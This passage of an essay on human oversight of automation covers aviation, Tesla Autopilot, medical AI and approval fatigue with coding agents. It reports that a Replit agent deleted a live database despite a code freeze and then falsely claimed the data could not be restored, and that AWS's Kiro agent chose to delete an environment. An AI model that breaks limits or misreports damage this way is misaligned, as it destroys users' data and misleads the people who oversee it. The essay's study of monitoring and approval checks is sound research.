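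The cockpit made the problem harder to diagnose. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but no message reported this to the pilots. The screen instead listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilots fear they were flying too fast. A different alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began.

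The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings used for the warning as invalid, and the warning stopped. If the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice the pilot responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced it.

Wandering attention doesn't explain this crash. The copilots had been discussing the turbulence, and two minutes earlier they had changed course, probably to avoid bad weather. They lost track of what the aircraft was doing. They also lacked the skills they needed, more because they had never been trained in them than because they had forgotten them. Neither had practiced flying by hand at high altitude or dealing with unreliable airspeed readings there. They had done their stall exercises at low altitude and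 had expected the warning.

The BEA also studied earlier flights that had lost their speed readings while cruising. Their crews hadn't carried out the emergency procedure either, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. But none of these flights had tested the crews severely, and the aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths, so Air France, Airbus and the regulators believed that relying on crews to follow the procedure had dealt with the risk.

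The pilot would have been safer doing less at first. In the reduced control mode, the aircraft would still have stayed roughly level if he had left the nose alone and made small corrections to keep the wings level, although it would soon have needed more thrust. In principle, a computer could have held the nose steady for another minute while displaying a message about what had failed. The crash is therefore evidence against abrupt handoffs at least as much as against human pilots.

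### Flying by hand and working out what is wrong

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested whether airline pilots could still handle the controls and, separately, whether they could still keep track of a flight. Sixteen pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

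The pilots were a little rusty but could still fly by hand, though only two said they ever practiced with all the automatic aids off. They had more trouble without the navigation computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and what should happen next. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading.

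In the hardest test, Casner and colleagues blocked the system that supplies every airspeed display, much as ice had done on flight 447. They also disabled the messages that normally help pilots identify such faults. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, so they had kept the basic reaction to a stall. Half of the pilots had no more than two stall warnings before they solved the problem, while the others had between four and 13.

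During the climb away from the runway, pilots did worse with partial automation than with full manual control. They missed 12 of 32 speed targets when they steered by hand but left the thrust to the computer, and only two when they controlled both. One possible reason is that they didn't fully understand how the automatic thrust behaved without the autopilot.

About every two minutes, a researcher asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and 7% of the time when they flew without automatic aids. The pilots whose minds wandered most also made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing.

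That may be right, but with 16 pilots it is hard to rule out that some of them are easily distracted and would have made more errors anyway. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown by hand, so it can't show how much skill pilots had lost through automation. The copilot in the simulator had instructions not to point out problems, whereas a real copilot would have done so.

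### Drivers with their hands on the wheel

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise constantly. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path in 211 of them, and 14 people died in those collisions.

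In 109 of the crashes, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard was visible before impact. In 59 of them, it would have been visible to an attentive driver for at least five seconds, in which a car at 65 miles per hour travels about 480 feet. In 19, it was visible for more than ten seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. In Virginia in July 2023, for example, a Tesla ran into the side of a truck that was turning across its path. An attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

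Fortune (2022) reported an earlier finding by the regulator that many drivers had their hands on the wheel, which met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, but took no action. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the handoff to help.

In another 111 crashes, drivers seem to have switched off the automatic steering without realizing it, for example by turning the wheel slightly, while the cruise control stayed on. NHTSA examined 55 of these in detail, and 43 of the cars crashed within five seconds. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched its own off, which can discourage people from helping to drive, whereas other companies' systems paused when the driver steered and then resumed. How often drivers catch problems therefore depends partly on how engineers design the handoff. In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical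 safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

None of this shows that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. NHTSA studied crashes, not the times when Autopilot or the driver prevented one. It also couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly receives data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record.

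In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to improve Autopilot's warnings and controls. Four months later the regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, citing further crashes and its own preliminary tests of updated cars. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that about 99% of the recalled cars had the remedy by January 2026, so missed updates can't explain much of any driver inattention that remains.

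The regulator has also been investigating Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that a driver must still supervise. In spring 2026 it extended the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles and moved it to the stage that usually comes before a possible recall, according to heise online's *Tesla's remote control function*. In June it opened a special investigation after a Tesla using an automated driving feature hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside, as ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reports.

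### How long drivers need

Even with a clear warning, people need time to take over. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or another device.

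Designers have to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. They took from about 2 to 26 seconds. At 65 miles per hour, the slowest would have traveled nearly half a mile before taking over.

Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take hold of the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A driver given five seconds' notice may therefore have their hands back on the wheel in time but not yet have their full ability to drive. Most of these experiments took place in simulators, where people expect something to happen and know they can't be hurt, so the times may be different on real roads.

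### A tool can weaken its user too

A tool never takes the controls, so its operator doesn't have to take them back in a hurry. But people can also come to rely on a tool's advice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this reliance in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Doctors perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the video screen and the doctor decides what to do about them, so the AI is close to a tool in the strict sense.

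Four Polish centers introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. If reliance on AI caused the whole drop, the doctors were missing adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

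The study was observational, and other things may have changed between the two periods. Critics pointed out that the centers did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 instead of 795, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The patients may also have been different. Even with the AI's help, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. Loss of skill can't easily explain that unless the AI was also of little use.

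Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognize an adenoma. In older research that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots kept well-learned hand-eye skills through four months without flying, though their mental skills got much worse. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less carefully when there wasn't one. That would be a change in attention, which is probably easier to reverse than a lost skill. The study is a reason to check whether a tool lowers its operator's catch rate, but it is too weak to show by how much.

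### Two ways to do better

Flying has become much safer while automation has spread. *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimated that the chance of a passenger being killed on boarding a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, weather radar and air traffic control account for some of the improvement, so these figures don't measure the effect of autopilots. But they show that people supervising highly automated machines can achieve a very low accident rate.

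Airline pilots work in pairs and check each other. They regularly practice emergencies in simulators and follow procedures that airlines revise after accidents. After the crash of flight 447, the BEA recommended compulsory practice in flying by hand near a stall, including at high altitude, and US rules now require airline pilots to train for full stalls. Most drivers, by contrast, take one test when they are young and never practice taking over from an automatic system. Someone using AI at work may get no training in handling its failures.

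People can also deal with situations that nobody has planned for. In January 2009 a flock of geese disabled both engines of a US Airways Airbus soon after it left New York. The captain landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The crew had no checklist for losing both engines at so low an altitude. The aircraft's computers helped by guarding against a stall. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers are wrong to treat the variability of human performance mainly as a liability, because few training programs, procedures or automatic systems would work without it. Improvising can also go badly, as it did on Flight 447.

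The other approach is to remove the handoff, as Waymo does with robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) compared 56.7 million miles of these trips, up to January 2025, with human driving on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes that injured anyone.

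Driverless cars appear to be safer than human drivers. They drive only in areas that the company running them has prepared for, and they can usually stop if they meet something they can't handle. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and a car that relies on its driver as a backup often doesn't stop in that situation. Full automation may therefore be safer than supervision where the task is narrow and there is a safe way to stop.

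The comparison has limits. Waymo's own researchers made it, and the human drivers included people who were drunk, tired or driving old cars. The comparison left out attentive people supervising a good driver-assistance system, which would be the fairest test of a person and a machine together. Serious crashes were so rare that the true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 39% to 99%. Americans die on the roads at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles is too little driving to learn much about deaths.

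Robotaxis can also repeat the same mistake across a whole fleet. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations. Most of the violations happened after Waymo had completed a software update meant to fix the problem, CBT News reports. A human driver who passes a stopped school bus may learn from a fine, but the fine won't change how anyone else drives. A software update, whether good or faulty, affects every car that receives it.

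### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that people near an automated system can be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Flight 447. Early accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, although other people had designed the warnings and decided what training the pilots received.

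Operators can still be at fault under this argument. The pilots' own movements of the controls did cause the stall. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors had picked her up more than five seconds earlier, but the software failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down and could have seen the danger by watching the road. Both the driver and the company had made the crash more likely. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

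Courts can also blame companies rather than pilots. In May 2026 an appeals court in Paris convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over flight 447 and found them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned a 2023 acquittal, in which a lower court had found errors but no certain causal link to the crash. Airways reports that the companies should have dealt sooner with known risks, including ice in the probes and inadequate pilot training.

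Blame affects safety because a company that expects its operators to be blamed has less reason to pay for clearer warnings or better training. The Paris court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, less than €1,000 for each person who died. The damage to the companies' reputations may matter more to them than the fine.

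## Approving an AI's actions: evidence from coding assistants

A coding assistant may ask its user for permission to run a command, edit a file or open a website dozens or hundreds of times a day, and nearly all of these requests are harmless. Having to approve so many can make the user less attentive, which is called approval fatigue. An airline pilot, by contrast, may go years without having to take over from the autopilot in an emergency.

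A coding assistant that asks before acting is an approval-gated agent. How much this improves safety depends on whether the user refuses the rare request that would delete a database or publish a password.

### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic, the company behind Claude Code, studied whether 1,053 paid testers would approve a dangerous command (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The testers did coding work in a project created only for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, a research vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automated check it had built to take over most approvals.

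The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the check stopped 937, or 89.0%:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

An unsupervised agent would have run all 1,053 commands. If a tester had to approve each one, it would have run 910 (86%). By this measure, the approval step made the agent only a little safer than an autonomous one.

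Having a typical tester review commands alongside the check hardly helps either. Together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The tester would have caught six of the 116 that the check missed. At the rate testers refused dangerous commands in general, that number would have been about 16, so these commands seem to have been harder for people too. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each request takes five seconds to approve. People would then spend about 244 hours approving requests for each dangerous command that they caught and the check missed. That much time would be worth spending to save a company's only copy of its data, but not to save $1,000.

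In the table, the testers let through about 7.8 times as many dangerous commands as the check did. An agent under the check could therefore do about 7.8 times as much work (N in the sum for expected harm) before its expected losses matched those of an agent whose actions people approve. This assumes that the same share of commands is dangerous in both cases and that those which get through do equal damage on average. If each command the check missed did twice as much damage, the figure would fall to 3.9.

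In practice, N seems to have risen much less than that. Among business customers, users of the check produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). But these users may already have been more productive, and an agent working without interruptions may take more actions per pull request.

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the check's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

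Each tester had only one test item, so it's unclear whether one in seven read every request carefully or all of them read about one request in seven. A company could improve its catch rate by choosing the right people only in the first case.

The testers also lost nothing if they approved the wrong command, whereas a programmer who does so may destroy months of their own work. Real users may therefore be more careful, though testers who know that someone is evaluating them have their own reason to pay attention. The study also doesn't include a false alarm rate, which is how often the check blocks harmless commands. Without that rate, it's hard to judge how useful the check is, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones and still be useless. Anthropic's check clearly doesn't block everything, since it blocked something in only about 10% of sessions at one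 customer, the software company Gusto.

Anthropic had an interest in the results, which it published when announcing that it was making the check the default in its own product. In October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. This probably doesn't account for the whole gap of 75 percentage points, but the true gap in ordinary work could be much smaller.

Real sessions showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Among these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The ratio is about 2.6, compared with 7.8 in the experiment. Users had chosen which method to use, so differences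 in the kind of work they were doing may explain some of the gap.

### A test in which people did better

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 11 actions that the day's tasks required and seven that went further than the user had asked, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

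This task was easier than the one in the coding study for several reasons. Every request described the action in plain language. Participants should have refused more than a third of the requests, so they had good reason to keep reading, and the session took only about 11 minutes. Deciding whether you want a lounge pass is also easier than working out what a line of code will delete.

Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would appreciate. The group refused about 68% of the other unrequested actions.

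Yan also tested two ways of reducing the number of requests. In one group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions by itself and left ten for the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants refused 53.9% of the seven, so having fewer requests didn't make them more careful. Another group first wrote rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead in this group.

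The group with rules stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions, the worst result of the three groups. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected already. The groups weren't perfectly comparable, because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules. The 11-minute sessions were also too short to tire anyone much. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that people who are spared harmless requests will read the others more closely.

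### From single actions to whole plans

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they evidently read the plans. Most rejections are probably because the user wants something different, not because the plan is dangerous.

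Many users avoid some or all of the permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. About 62% had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. Without an automated check, these users would often have no check at all.

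Anthropic found in its February study that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupt more. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the difference in automatic approval may just be people changing a setting to suit them. The company concluded that experienced users still exercise oversight, but in a different way, and argued against laws that would require a person to approve every action.

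The reasons people give for interrupting support only part of this conclusion. People most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons in the study. Interrupting is also a poor defense against a single bad command, because a person needs several seconds to read it and the computer may run it in less than one.

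People mostly keep the larger decisions. In about 400,000 sessions, users made around 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). Each user message set off about ten actions on average. People who seemed to know the subject well delegated more, with about 12 actions per message compared with five for novices. Novices reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. Claude rated the sessions itself, and its success ratings measure whether the work got done, not whether it caused any damage.

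Programmers describe their supervision in much the same way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when necessary. They step in mostly because the agent has misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% step in because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

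So users seem to oversee the agent's direction through fewer, larger decisions, while most of its individual steps are checked by software or not at all. This works well when the plan itself is bad, but poorly when a sensible plan includes one bad step. For example, a user may rightly approve a plan to free up space on a test server, and 20 minutes later the agent may write a command that deletes the wrong disk.

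Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes often approve at least one kind of action without a close look. Among other developers, 67% do, a difference small enough to be chance. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approve at least one kind of action this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions, Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the difference remained. All of this is self-reported, and the sample wasn't meant to represent developers in general.

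In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They found that how closely people checked an agent's actions also depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may only be tired.

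Some engineers therefore save their attention for the work that matters most. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews for Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who leaves ordinary work to the automated check but verifies each action by hand when the agent is working on live systems. Anthropic also recommends checking high-stakes changes by hand. The low catch rate among Anthropic's testers may not apply to this kind of review, because they weren't reviewing a few requests that they knew to be important. Nobody has published a catch rate for people who are.

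### Who deleted the database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing what they want. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, Fortune reports, along with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that the usual method of restoring the data wouldn't work. Lemkin recovered the data manually.

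The agent seems at first to bear nearly all the responsibility, because it ignored an explicit instruction and gave its user false information about the damage. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had panicked and that this was a catastrophic failure on its part. This confession is weak evidence, because a language model can produce such an apology without any insight into what caused its behavior.

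Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, largely blamed the company's own design. He wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. The freeze had been an instruction that the agent was still able to break. Replit also began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat, which would turn it back into something close to a tool. Lemkin regretted believing the agent, and told Fortune that next time he would challenge such a claim and find out that it was wrong.

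Accounts of the December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, disagree more sharply about the Kiro agent's role. The *Financial Times* version, as summarized in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, comes from four people familiar with the matter. Kiro reportedly chose to delete and rebuild its environment. It had the same permissions as its operator, and the engineers didn't need approval from a second person, which AWS would normally require. In this version, the engineers gave the agent too much freedom and it made a bad choice.

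Amazon calls the cause "user error". By its account, a person set up the permissions wrongly and the agent was not to blame. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says the problem affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers asked about it.

Both accounts can be mostly true. The permissions made the deletion possible, and it happened that day because the agent decided to delete the environment. Amazon's comparison with other developer tools leaves out the agent's decision, since an ordinary program doesn't decide for itself that deletion is the best way to fix a problem. But an engineer with the same permissions might have made the same choice, and Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

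Amazon's managers also had a part in the outage. Leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and was tracking who used it, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Calling the outage "user error" leaves out that the engineer was doing what the company encouraged, with permissions the company had granted. This fits Elish's warning about operators who absorb the blame for a system. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems. That should help if the reviewer gets few requests and has time to read them, but less if the reviewer starts approving them out of habit.

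In March 2026 Amazon discussed several recent outages on its shopping site, one of which involved an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again called this user error, and said that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The AI took no autonomous action, so this was a tool with an operator in nearly the strict sense. The engineer had a chance to check the advice before acting on it, which no one had with Kiro's reported deletion, but the engineer and the tool still contributed to an outage.

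### More code than people can read

Approving commands protects against harmful actions an agent might take while it works. Problems in the code it writes can be caught in code review, where another developer usually reads a pull request and either approves it or asks for changes before it becomes part of the program.

Agents that need fewer approvals make this second job larger. If a team receives 25% more pull requests and its reviewers work the same hours, each request gets 20% less time on average. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looks plausible. Most said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

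Reviewers also seem to become more lenient with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, writing 11,429 reviews over seven months. They approved 27.9% of requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

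Reviewers may have been right to approve more, because the agents may have been getting better. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality, but they found that the size of the requests hadn't changed and that approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, though better code would also have given them fewer faults to comment on. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests that reviewers had a growing backlog.

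Even at the end, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the requests, compared with 97% for single actions in Claude Code. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since a reviewer can comment without approving or rejecting. But code review is clearly not yet as automatic as approving commands has become for many people.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for code written by people. Maintainers apparently trusted the agents at first and later became more cautious.

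The two findings can both be true, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed the code, while Yu and colleagues measured how reviewers behaved. A project can start reviewing every pull request while its reviewers read each one less closely. Agents' code is independently reviewed more often than human-written code if the developer who launched the agent counts as a reviewer, and less often if that developer counts as the author. That developer was the only reviewer for about 40% of agent-written requests, and a similar arrangement held for 21.5% of human-written ones.

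Other counts are just as hard to interpret. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that in popular projects, 61% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments. But developers may read code without leaving a comment, so 61% is an upper limit on the share that went unreviewed. When people do review AI-generated code, they can take more trouble over it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

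### Learning to supervise

Reviewers must recognize bad code, which programmers have traditionally learned to do by writing and fixing code. Bainbridge foresaw that plant operators would supervise work they had never done by hand. Young programmers may be the first large group for whom AI creates the same problem.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 52 mostly junior engineers learned Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Some had an AI assistant, and the others wrote the code by hand. Everyone then took a quiz on what they had just used. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, the group with AI scored 17 percentage points lower and finished only about two minutes sooner, and that time difference could be due to chance.

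The AI group did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults, which are the skills someone needs to supervise an AI. How people used the assistant may have mattered a lot. Four participants who had the assistant do most of the work averaged below 40% on the quiz, while five who asked it for explanations averaged above 65%. These groups are very small, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked more questions. The experiment also measured only how much people learned in one session, so it doesn't show whether experienced programmers forget what they already know.

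Depending on AI can also leave people unable to maintain the software they build with it. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with unrestricted access to AI built software as productively as people with a more structured form of help. When both groups later had to maintain the software without AI, the unrestricted group failed 77% of the time and the structured group 39%. Both groups had used AI, so the form of the help may matter as much as having it.

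Over several years the effects look smaller. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so the study measured likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed stronger signs improved more slowly. A typical increase in this measure went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or 6% of the average gain.

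The pattern was weaker, and possibly absent, among users who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Yao's explanation is that qualifying selects for people who use AI to help them practice rather than to replace their practice. Another possible explanation is that the strongest programmers improve however they work.

In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that when they work with AI, they rely less on documentation and learn fewer programming languages or learn them more superficially. That may be sensible if the AI reliably knows the languages, just as few programmers today learn to write the machine code their computers run. But it becomes a problem when the AI is wrong and nobody on the team can tell.

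There is still little evidence that experienced programmers are losing skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the evidence as limited to industry usage data and programmers' self-reports, with no causal evidence yet. Employers could gather better evidence fairly cheaply. Just as airlines test pilots in simulators, a software company could occasionally plant a known fault in a copy of its program and ask reviewers to find it without AI.
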